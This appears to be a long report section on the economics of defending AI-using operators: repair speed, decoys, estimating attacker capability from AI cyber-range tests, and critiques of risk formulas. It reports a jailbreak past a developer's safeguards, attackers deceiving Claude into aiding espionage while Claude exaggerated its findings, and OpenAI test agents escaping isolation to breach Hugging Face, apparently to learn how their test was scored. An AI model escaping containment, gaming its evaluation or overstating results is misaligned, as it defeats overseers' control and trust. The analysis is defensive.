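Customers can also lose a model entirely while its developer repairs it. Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) reports that the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, after Amazon reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more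 than 99% of the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often and passes blocked requests to an older model.

Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, but that included negotiations in Washington, so it doesn't show how long the repair took. An operator that had built its service on Fable 5 still lost that service for 19 days unless it had another model ready.

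### When an exploit pays

An attacker profits from finding an exploit if the daily takings, multiplied by the days until the flaw is fixed, exceed the cost of finding it. If a fraudster can take $2,000 a day from a refund assistant but must spend $20,000 to find a way in, the attack is profitable only if the fix takes more than ten days.

| Days until repair | Operators with the same weakness | Total takings | Profit |
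|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| 5 | 1 | $10,000 | −$10,000 |
| 5 | 10 | $100,000 | $80,000 |

If the fraudster attacks only one retailer, he breaks even after ten days, so a retailer that always repairs weaknesses within five is a poor target. If he attacks ten retailers with the same weakness at once, the exploit pays for itself in one day. This is a realistic worry because many operators rent the same few models. But when the retailers share a model, a single repair by its developer can protect all ten.

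The count of days until repair starts when the attacker first uses the exploit, so it includes the time before anyone notices. Suppose each retailer has a 10% chance of noticing on any given day. A retailer on its own will take ten days to notice, on average. If all ten report what they see to the developer, the chance that at least one of them notices is about 65% a day, and the average wait falls to about a day and a half. With one more day for the repair, the fraudster's expected takings from all ten drop from $220,000 to about $51,000, which still leaves a profit of $31,000. To eliminate that profit, the retailers would also have to lower the daily takings, for example with a tighter cap on refunds, or make the exploit more expensive to find.

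Anthropic's tests show why the cost of finding an exploit is hard to estimate. One tester found the only serious weakness in the final classifier in 30 hours, but the testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $3,000 for the one tester and $173,600 for the group. A fraudster who can't tell beforehand whether the search will be short should expect to spend closer to the larger figure, though a more skilled one may need far less. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts working outside the paid testing programme broke the third version completely, with substantial effort and automated tools.

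The second exploit is often cheaper to find than the first. A fraudster who has already spent $20,000 learning how the assistant behaves might need only $2,000 to find a variant that gets past a new signature. The variant earns that back in a day, so repairing exploits within five days no longer deters the fraudster. Google and Cisco generate variants and retrain on them, which matters because a repair that covers a whole family of attacks forces the fraudster to start again, while a narrow repair can leave further variants cheap to find.

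### Decoys

A defender can also try to waste the attacker's time. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (Cantelli-Forti, Marasco et al., 2026) proposes doing this with a fake server that intruders can log in to. The server has no legitimate users, so anyone who logs in is probably hostile. Ordinary code answers some of the intruder's commands, and a language model invents plausible output for others. The researchers want the server to remember each intruder separately, so that someone who installs a tool on Monday finds it still there on Thursday and carries on working.

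They would judge a decoy by how much attacker effort it uses up for each unit of the defender's resources. So far they have measured only the defender's side, not how much effort a real attacker would waste. In tests with five language models, better prompts and more use of ordinary code cut the cost of each session by about 63%, compared with a decoy that relied on the language model for everything. They have not yet tested the separate memories.

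Decoys might work even on attackers who never log in to one, by making them doubt what they steal. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues write the attacker's expected gain as the chance of reaching the target, times the attacker's confidence that it is genuine and useful, times its value, minus the cost of the operation. Suppose a retailer's customer database would sell for $60,000, and an attacker who spends $20,000 has a 50% chance of getting it. An attacker who is fully confident in the data expects to gain $10,000. If the possibility of decoys lowers that confidence to 60%, the attacker expects to lose $2,000.

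The retailer can get a more certain benefit from a much simpler decoy. It can plant a few invented customers in its database, each with an email address that it monitors and uses nowhere else. A message to one of those addresses is strong evidence that someone has copied the records. An attacker who knows about the trick still has to work out which customers are invented. The decoy costs almost nothing and helps the retailer notice a theft sooner, whether or not it wastes the thief's time.

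### Attacks that repair comes too late for

Fast repair protects no one until the first repair is made. With an $8,000 daily cap and a five-day repair time, the retailer using the original refund assistant could lose $40,000 to an attack nobody had seen before. The repair would mostly benefit other retailers. A large developer can accept such a loss in order to protect its customers as a whole, but that is little comfort to the customer attacked first.

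Fast repair also gives attackers a reason to keep quiet. A fraudster who takes $2,000 a day and lasts five days gets $10,000, while one who takes $200 a day and goes unnoticed by the repair team for 200 days gets $40,000. The retailer's random checks work better against the quiet fraudster than improved filters do, because he has already found something the filters miss and the checks don't depend on a warning from the assistant. If he takes the $200 as five refunds of $40, checking one refund in 20 will reach a fraudulent one after four or five days on average.

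Notes on a March 2026 talk by Google's Nicolas Lidzborski, *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google* (2026), report that he sees reactive filtering as a losing contest with attackers who keep adapting. He wanted structural limits on what the system can do, along with continuous testing.

Some attackers don't care about profit. A state that wants one company's records, or an activist who wants an embarrassing reply to post online, may keep going long after a fraudster would have given up. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues concede that decoys can't drain enough resources to stop an attacker who places almost unlimited value on the target, but they expect decoys to gain the defender time and information. Fast repair has the same limitation, since such an attacker may keep trying even when each attempt takes more resources.

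The most serious problem is harm that happens all at once. Fraud losses grow with each day a weakness stays open, so halving the repair time roughly halves them. But if an attacker copies the whole customer database in the first hour, the retailer loses the same records whether it closes the weakness that evening or a month later. Similarly, blocking a jailbreak doesn't take back the dangerous instructions it has already yielded.

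## How well operators can estimate what attackers can do

Operators need some estimate of what attackers can do to specify an attacker to defend against, or to raise defences when attackers become more dangerous. Engineers who prefer to limit damage or repair weaknesses quickly say their approaches depend less on such an estimate.

Operators who cap losses or repair weaknesses quickly need to know less about what attackers can do, but they still need some estimate. The retailer's $50 cap is enforced by a server in its own network, and an attacker who takes over that server can change the cap. A team that aims to repair weaknesses within five days has assumed something about what attackers can spend and earn in that time. A good estimate would therefore help every operator, if anyone can make one.

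### What the evidence can show

Governments have the broadest view. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which assesses AI-enabled attacks up to 2028, draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and open sources, a combination no retailer could gather for itself. But it covers threats to the whole country, so a retailer can't tell from the assessment who is about to email it.

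Such forecasts tend to get the direction of change right but are less useful on the details. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC expected that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, leading to more attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. Attacks did increase in the autumn of 2026, but many relied on default passwords and badly configured services. A retailer that had responded to the forecast only by installing fixes faster would still have been exposed to those attacks.

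Incident records show which routes attackers have used. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to 31 August 2026, gave support in 337 cases and judged 80 nationally significant, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began through a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a remote-access service. The records leave out attacks that nobody noticed or reported, and they give little indication of the most an attacker could have done.

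Records also arrive late. The NCSC published these figures on 3 November, as techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* notes, but they do not cover a rise in automated attacks that began in September, just after the reporting year ended. The NCSC described that rise three weeks after publishing the figures.

The retailer's own logs are more specific. Suppose they contain 3,000 hostile emails, none of which obtained a refund by manipulating the assistant. A common rule of thumb divides three by the number of failed attempts to get an upper limit on the success rate. If future hostile emails resemble these, the retailer can therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 will succeed. That still allows up to 40 successes if automated attackers send 40,000 emails. The calculation also assumes that staff noticed every success, and it doesn't cover attackers who haven't written yet.

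Researchers can get round some of these problems by measuring the tools instead of the attackers.

### Measured capability as a floor

If a freely available AI model can break into a certain kind of network, anyone who can run the model can do so too, whatever their own skill. The retailer can therefore use the model's measured capability as a minimum estimate of what its attackers can do, even without knowing who they are.

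The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. Some of its tests cover a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, at levels from beginner to expert with more than ten years' experience. Others use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must plan and carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

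In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling about every eight months. At that pace, it would nearly triple in a year.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the design. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and AISI did not plant a route for an attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

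AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run as $168 and the median time as 15.4 hours.

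At that price, even an attacker in RAND's lowest class, an amateur with $1,000, could pay for five runs. A small budget is therefore becoming a poor sign of low capability. But AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, a version an amateur can't buy.

### How long before everyone has it

AISI estimates the minimum capability available to the general public by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Developers can't monitor or ban the people who use these copies, and users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse requests.

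AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding an older closed model with a similar score and comparing release dates. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on single-skill tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On cyber ranges, it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. In 2025, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months.

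The open models were cheaper as well. A long run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost $1.19 but didn't get as far. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American models. Closed models had made unusually large gains in April 2026, and AISI had warned that its four-to-seven-month figure did not predict whether open models would repeat them.

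The retailer can still use the gap to estimate how long it may have to prepare. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open models trail by four to seven months, one with similar hacking ability will appear between January and April 2027. The 2025 gap of six to ten months would put it between March and July. Kimi K3's results suggest that even the later dates may be too early, but a retailer that needs three months to rebuild its network has to start before it knows whether they are.

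Some attackers won't have to wait either, because criminals also get access to closed models through illegal resellers. The developer's safeguards may still limit what they can do with those models.

### Why the floor is not a ceiling

AISI says its results probably understate what the Astra models can do. Better software around the models, a larger budget or a skilled person guiding them might improve the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Real attackers may also have bribed an employee, or know of a software flaw they have kept secret for years.

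Other features of the test made the attack easier. The models started with more access than AISI had intended because a router was misconfigured. No security staff were watching, one of Windows' main protections was off, and the systems lacked any fixes issued since September. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test future models from starting points both inside and outside the network.

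The test shows what the models can do against a network like Zero Energy, and each operator has to judge how closely its own network resembles that one. Haigh (2026), in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, the NCSC's comment on the test, warned that the pace of AI progress changes the risks for every organisation. He also cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many real company networks. AISI ran the test without a security team, but that gives a retailer with nobody watching its servers at night little reason to discount the result.

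The retailer can also learn little from the test about how easily someone could talk the refund assistant into giving a refund. The test provides a minimum estimate of what attackers could do to the retailer's servers, but the assistant would need other tests.

The most optimistic case for forecasting an upper limit on what attackers can do comes from *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole's (2026) testimony to a US House subcommittee. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers support. He argued that the hacking ability of the newest models was on trend and should have surprised nobody. He cited researchers who predicted in early 2025 that the top score on a software engineering benchmark would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models reached about 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for its Mythos model soon afterwards.

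That is a respectable forecast, but a smooth trend in skill can produce a sudden change in what attackers achieve. Suppose an attack needs 32 steps in a row, as in The Last Ones, and the model gets only one try at each. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will finish about 3% of its attacks, while one that succeeds 99% of the time will finish about 72%. A forecaster who misjudged the success rate per step by nine percentage points would therefore have been wrong about whether the network was safe.

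### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. In November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributed the activity with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that its model, Claude, had done 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a small number of important decisions.

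Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse to help with such attacks, but the attackers deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. The company had expected attackers to hand over more of their work to AI, but was surprised by how quickly they did so at this scale. The NCSC's forecast was similarly right about the direction of change but wrong about its speed.

Operators also shouldn't assume from this campaign that AI made the attackers good at everything. The attackers relied mainly on widely available security tools, and Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work. Even with its own logs, Anthropic first published a figure for the attack's speed that was far too high and had to correct it.

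Most of what the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which could see it because the attackers were using its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer would have had logs, and each target would have seen only its own part of the attack.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Before July 2026, few operators estimating what attackers could do would have thought to include AI agents that another company was testing. An intruder broke into Hugging Face, the model repository, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had identified its source. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking ability, as its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) later described.

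OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

In the four days between the disclosure and OpenAI's discovery, an analyst working from the usual list of attackers would have considered criminals, hostile states, activists and insiders, none of whom was responsible. Even if Hugging Face had correctly guessed the attacker's capability, it would have learned little about what the attacker wanted, and so about which systems to check first. OpenAI, by contrast, knew that the agents could hack because it was testing that ability, but it was wrong about where they could do it.

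### Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster

Cases like these don't necessarily show that attackers have new abilities. The main finding of the NCSC's advice *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, is that attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses more quickly. Since September, UK organisations had reported a wave of attacks that used software in which groups of AI agents search for weaknesses. Security testers had built these programs, such as ARTEX, for legitimate work. Attackers ran them at low cost, often with open models, and the incidents included break-ins and disrupted services.

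According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the attackers were exploiting default or leaked passwords, weaknesses in the interfaces between programs, and configuration mistakes. They weren't using new software flaws, or even well-known ones that organisations had failed to fix. Three weeks earlier, at the launch of the NCSC's annual review, its chief executive, Richard Horne, had likewise said the danger had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", but because attackers could now find long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale, according to the magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*.

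Speed alone can make an old weakness much more dangerous. Suppose the retailer has left an administration page online with its default password. If there is a one in 1,000 chance each day that an attacker tries the password, the page has an even chance of staying safe for nearly two years. If automated searching raises the daily chance to one in ten, that period falls to about a week. The attackers have learned nothing new, but the retailer's employees have far less time to notice the mistake. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* relays a similar warning from the NCSC, that attackers can now find within minutes weaknesses that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

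A week after this advice, AISI reported that the Astra models had devised new techniques to get through Zero Energy. The findings are compatible, because the NCSC described what attackers were doing and AISI measured what the best tools could do. Attackers have little reason to use an expensive new technique while default passwords still work. As more operators fix basic mistakes, attackers will need better techniques, and AISI's result suggests they will be able to get them.

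The retailer should still fix the familiar weaknesses first. The NCSC's advice includes taking services off the public internet where possible, limiting how many requests an account can make, and planting false login details that reveal an intruder who tries them. None of this requires knowing precisely what the attacker can do. A week later, Haigh gave similar but more urgent advice, urging organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days".

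### How wide the estimate has to be

If the retailer made an honest estimate in December 2026, the low end would be a person with little skill who downloads a free attack program and a cheap open model and leaves them running day and night. For attacks on the retailer's servers, the high end would have to include someone who can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy. In RAND's terms, the range runs from an amateur to at least a crime syndicate, and the same person could move from one end to the other by changing models.

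An estimate like this goes out of date quickly. The NCSC now advises organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Open-weight models trail the leading closed models by perhaps four months, so the retailer should review its estimate at least every four months, and sooner if its developer reports a new kind of attack or a much more capable open model appears. It can make the review quicker by writing down which test or report each part of the estimate depends on.

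The low end will mostly move up, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The retailer can support the low end with published measurements, but it has much less evidence for the high end. Even with the NCSC's help and five months of work on a single network, AISI overestimated how long that network would hold out.

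## Choosing a level of defence when the estimate is poor

The retailer has to pay for some level of defence this year, even though its estimate of its attackers' capability ranges from an amateur's to a crime syndicate's. Many organisations set their budget by multiplying such an estimate by the damage they expect.

### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

The US Department of Homeland Security has long used the formula *risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence*. Threat is the probability of an attack, or the number expected in a year. Vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. If the retailer expects ten serious attempts a year on its refund assistant, each with a 30% chance of success and an average loss of $5,000 when it succeeds, its risk is $15,000 a year.

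The formula works well for floods. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces its use to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. Records of past flows show how often a river will rise to a given height, engineers can calculate whether a levee will hold, and census data shows which buildings would flood. Calculating any one of these numbers does not change the others.

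In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) argued that terrorism is different. One of his objections is that the formula ignores correlations between its parts. Suppose an attempt on the refund assistant succeeds 10% of the time by day and 50% of the time at night, when no staff are watching. The average is 30%, as before. But if fraudsters know that attempts succeed more often at night and all write then, the ten attempts will cost $25,000.

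Cox also objected that risk scores don't show where to spend money. A $90,000 risk ranks above a $20,000 one even if $1,000 would remove the smaller risk and $80,000 would barely reduce the larger. In that case, the retailer should start with the smaller.

His most important objection is that an intelligent attacker's choice depends on the defence. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking makes it wrong by choosing the third attack, because the defender will be ready for the top two and the bottom two probably won't work.

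Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may still know things that the defender doesn't. In another of their examples, an attacker can afford only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the target is undefended. The defender can cut that to 100,000 by defending against one plan, or to 200,000 by defending against both. A defender who relies on conventional analysis would expect plan B and spend the whole budget defending against it. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether a plan will work, and the best defence depends on how much he can find out.

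| What the attacker can check beforehand | Expected deaths if the defender protects only against B | Expected deaths if the defender partly protects against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work (he prefers A if both will) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

If the defender doesn't know which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst expected result is least bad, which here means protecting against both. The refund assistant is closer to the lower rows than to the top one, because a fraudster can test an attack with a $5 claim before trying it in earnest.

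Past data can mislead the defender too. In a third example, attacks of type A have succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, even though B works better for both skilled and ordinary attackers. Skilled attackers succeed 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, while ordinary ones succeed 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. A has the higher overall rate because nearly all the skilled attackers chose it. If the defender relies on the overall rates and strengthens its protection against A, the skilled attackers will move to B and do better than before. A retailer that compares fraud rates between its email and its web chat could make the same mistake.

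### What defenders of the formula say

Brown and Cox were answering Ezell and colleagues, who argued in 2010 that expected damage is a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. Ezell and colleagues also argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, so the probability of an attack is no different in kind from the probability of a flood. Ezell later wrote in a letter that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the critics' methods would work at full scale.

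Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't consider facts they don't have, and that one small counterexample disproves a general claim. Ezell had also cited a US military system for predicting political crises, whose standards were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation which found that a crude model could nearly meet both standards by predicting no change in any country. Such a model misses every new conflict. Similarly, a retailer that always predicts "no new kind of attack tomorrow" will be right almost every day but will miss every new kind of attack.

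The critics overstate their case in places. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research to claim that experts predict such events slightly worse than random guessing, but Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments found that selected and trained forecasters did much better than chance. Their counterexamples also don't rule out using probabilities. An analyst who asked what the attacker could check beforehand would get the two-plan example right, and Brown and Cox accept that analysts can build models that account for this. The examples do show that a threat estimate made before choosing a defence may no longer be true afterwards.

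The National Research Council similarly found the formula suitable for breaking risk into parts, but "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. Analysts could in principle allow for the correlations and still multiply, but they would need a more complex method to represent how a change in one part alters the others. The retailer can therefore use the three headings as a checklist, as long as it doesn't treat the multiplied result as a forecast.

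### Modelling the attacker's choice

In *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009), Rios Insua, Rios and Banks combined statistical risk analysis with game theory to deal with intelligent opponents. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) presents the method as a response to the failings of both fields, including those Cox had identified.

Game theory, which the Los Angeles airport used to schedule its patrols, already models an attacker who responds to the defence. But according to *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020), it usually assumes that each side knows what the other wants and believes. It also tends to recommend expensive protection because it assumes the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible, when many opponents are less ruthless or less calculating.

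Adversarial risk analysis takes only the defender's side and treats whatever the defender doesn't know about the attacker as uncertain. Applied to the retailer, it would work roughly like this:

1. The retailer writes down what a fraud gang wants, what it knows and what it can do. For each unknown, such as the gang's costs, it gives a range and says how likely each value is.
2. A computer draws one value for each unknown and works out what a gang with those values would do against a particular defence. It repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs in which the gang attacks is the probability of an attack against that defence.
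3. The retailer repeats the second step for each defence it is considering, adds up the expected losses and the cost of the defence, and picks the cheapest.

Suppose a gang could take $150,000 from the retailer, and the retailer believes that an attack would cost the gang anything from nothing to $200,000, with every amount equally likely. The attack has a 75% chance of being profitable, so the expected loss is $112,500. If a stronger defence cut the takings to $40,000, that chance would fall to 20% and the expected loss to $8,000. An analyst who kept the probability at 75% would predict a loss of $30,000 and undervalue the defence.

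Banks and colleagues separate three kinds of uncertainty. The retailer may not know how an attack will turn out, even if it knows what both sides will do. It may not know the gang's aims, beliefs or resources. And it may not know how the gang makes decisions. The gang might calculate carefully or copy whatever worked last month, and the retailer can assign a probability to each possibility. Gangs may also try to guess what the retailer expects of them, but Banks and colleagues note that people rarely take such reasoning beyond a second step.

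*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) also covers a third move, in which the defender recovers after an attack. This lets an operator compare spending on filters with spending on faster repair.

The method's obvious weakness is that the retailer made up the range from nothing to $200,000. Banks and colleagues admit that predicting the attacker's action is the hardest part, and that every version of the method takes significant effort. Brown and Cox would instead list the probabilities that fit the evidence and guard against the worst, without claiming to know which is more likely. Their approach is more honest if the retailer has only a hunch about what such gangs spend, but a retailer that has talked to the police about this has some reason to prefer one part of the range.

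Recent military research suggests how much an attacker's reaction can matter. Norris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty*, simulated placing 20 assets at five locations in the Indo-Pacific before a conflict. The simplest method filled the most valuable bases first, and readiness fell by 57.3% when the simulated adversary also favoured valuable bases. A second method averaged each base's value over a range of threats and scored up to 19.8% higher on a combined measure of readiness, geographic coverage and cost.

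A third method assumed that the adversary could see where the assets were. The computer placed the assets, shifted the threat towards the scenarios that would hit the most assets, and repeated these steps until the placement stopped changing, up to ten times. The method performed up to 158% better than a naive one when the starting picture of the threat was deceptive. But Norris and colleagues found no clear benefit when the threat was spread evenly or followed the value of the bases, and in a fourth setting the method partly failed to settle on a placement. They also used an equation to model how the adversary would react, so the gains depend on real adversaries reacting in much the same way.

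The retailer's nearest equivalent to a deceptive starting picture is a gang that sends hundreds of clumsy emails so that staff will stop watching the web chat. If the retailer suspects this, it has good reason to model how attackers react. A simpler calculation may do almost as well if its attackers just choose the most profitable target.

### Three postures and three rules

Suppose the retailer can choose a baseline, heightened or maximum posture, but doesn't know whether it will face a weak attacker or a strong one. The figures below are invented and are in tens of thousands of dollars a year.

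| Posture | Cost of the defence | Loss to a weak attacker | Total if weak | Loss to a strong attacker | Total if strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 3 | 40 | 41 |
| Heightened | 3 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 18 |
| Maximum | 12 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 4 | 16 |

Let *q* be the probability that the attacker is strong. The expected total is then 3 + 38*q* for the baseline posture, 4 + 14*q* for heightened and 12.5 + 3.5*q* for maximum. The baseline and heightened totals are equal when 24*q* = 1, or *q* is about 4%. The heightened and maximum totals are equal when 10.5*q* = 8.5, or *q* is about 81%. Baseline therefore has the lowest expected total when *q* is below about 4%, heightened when it is between about 4% and 81%, and maximum when it is above about 81%.

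A retailer that refuses to estimate *q* can choose the posture with the lowest worst-case total. Or it can choose the posture with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much more the retailer pays than if it had known the attacker in advance. For example, the best total against a strong attacker is 16 and the baseline total is 41, so the regret for choosing baseline is 41 − 16 = 25.

| Posture | Expected total, *q* = 2% | Expected total, *q* = 20% | Expected total, *q* = 90% | Worst total | Greatest regret |
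|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | **3.76** | 10.6 | 37.2 | 41 | 25 |
| Heightened | 4.28 | **6.8** | 16.6 | 18 | **2** |
| Maximum | 12.57 | 13.2 | **15.65** | **16** | 9.5 |

Under the worst-case rule, the retailer chooses the maximum level of defence. This in effect treats the strong attacker as certain to come, so the choice would be the same if the chance were one in a million. The choice also depends on which attackers the retailer lists, since it can always imagine a worse one.

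The regret rule selects heightened. It treats spending too much and losing too much as the same kind of mistake and compares only how large each could be. It requires good estimates of the losses but no estimate of *q*. If a strong attacker could do twice as much damage, the greatest regret would be 13 for heightened and stay at 9.5 for maximum, so the rule would select maximum instead. Heightened would still have the lowest expected cost for any *q* between about 2% and 40%.

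Minimising the expected cost makes the fullest use of evidence, but assumes that the retailer can put a number on *q* and afford an unlucky year. The calculation here also assumes that *q* stays the same whichever posture the retailer chooses, the mistake Cox complained about. Suppose instead that *q* is the chance that a strong gang is considering an attack, and that the gang's costs are as uncertain as in the earlier example. The gang would always attack the baseline posture, but would attack the heightened posture only 75% of the time and the maximum one 20% of the time. The boundaries then move from 4% and 81% to about 3.6% and 87%, so modelling the gang's decision hardly changes the answer here.

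### When a rough estimate is enough

The heightened posture is cheapest whether *q* is 10% or 60%, so the retailer doesn't need to know which. Brown and Cox make the general point that information has no value if it can't change a decision, however much it improves a prediction.

Anywhere in the heightened range, a perfect forecast of which attacker was coming would save the retailer between $10,000 and $20,000 a year on average. A threat intelligence subscription that costs more than that isn't worth buying for this decision alone. Real forecasts are far from perfect, so they would save less.

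The range from 4% to 81% is also wide by the standards of ordinary risk analysis. The top is about 19 times the bottom, while the National Research Council reports that even mature assessments of natural and industrial hazards are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten, or more. Norris and colleagues found in their simulation that planning for 5 to 20 well-chosen scenarios gave most of the benefit of planning for many.

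An operator can therefore find the values of *q* at which its choice would change, then check whether the evidence puts *q* clearly on one side of each. Near one of these values, the choice hardly matters because the two postures cost almost the same.

This stops working when a strong attacker could cause a catastrophe. Suppose the retailer has grown into a payments company and all the losses to a strong attacker are 100 times larger, at $40 million, $15 million and $4 million, while the defences cost the same. Baseline is cheapest only if *q* is below about 0.04%, or one in 2,500, and maximum is cheapest above about 0.8%, or one in 130. Maximum is also the choice under the regret rule.

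The top of the heightened range is still about 19 times the bottom, but the range covers probabilities that nobody can estimate well from experience. The company would need nearly 400 years without a strong attacker to be 95% confident that the yearly chance of one was below 0.8%, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. In the original example, a retailer that knew only that *q* was under 5% could have chosen baseline and paid at most about $2,000 a year more than with the best posture. Here, with the same estimate, any of the three postures could be the best. If the true figure were 5%, the expected totals would be about $2 million for baseline, $790,000 for heightened and $325,000 for maximum.

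The company may do better to make the catastrophe impossible than to estimate its probability. If it can redesign its system so that no single attack reaches more than a hundredth of the money, the losses return to those in the first table. When *q* is 1%, the lowest expected total then falls from about $165,000 to about $34,000, so the redesign is worth up to $131,000 a year. It is worth more if *q* is higher.

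### A ceiling on spending

Economists have also looked for a limit on what an organisation should spend on security. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model for working out how much more to spend, given the expected loss under existing defences. Under this model, an organisation should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) explains that Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves relating spending to the chance of a breach. For both, the best amount of extra spending is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

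In one of these families, each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining loss. If the expected loss starts at *L* and the organisation spends *z*, the remaining loss is *L* × *e*^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how effective the spending is. The sum of remaining loss and spending is lowest when *z* = ln(*kL*)/*k*. As a share of *L*, this spending is ln(*kL*)/(*kL*), which peaks at 1/*e* when *kL* equals *e*. The table applies this to an expected loss of $100,000.

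| How much each $10,000 cuts the remaining loss | Best amount to spend | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5,000 | $94,900 |
| 24% | $36,800 | $36,400 |
| 50% | $27,900 | $14,400 |
| 90% | $13,600 | $4,300 |

Spending gets close to the ceiling only when protection works moderately well, because the retailer has little reason to buy much protection that works badly and soon has enough if it works very well.

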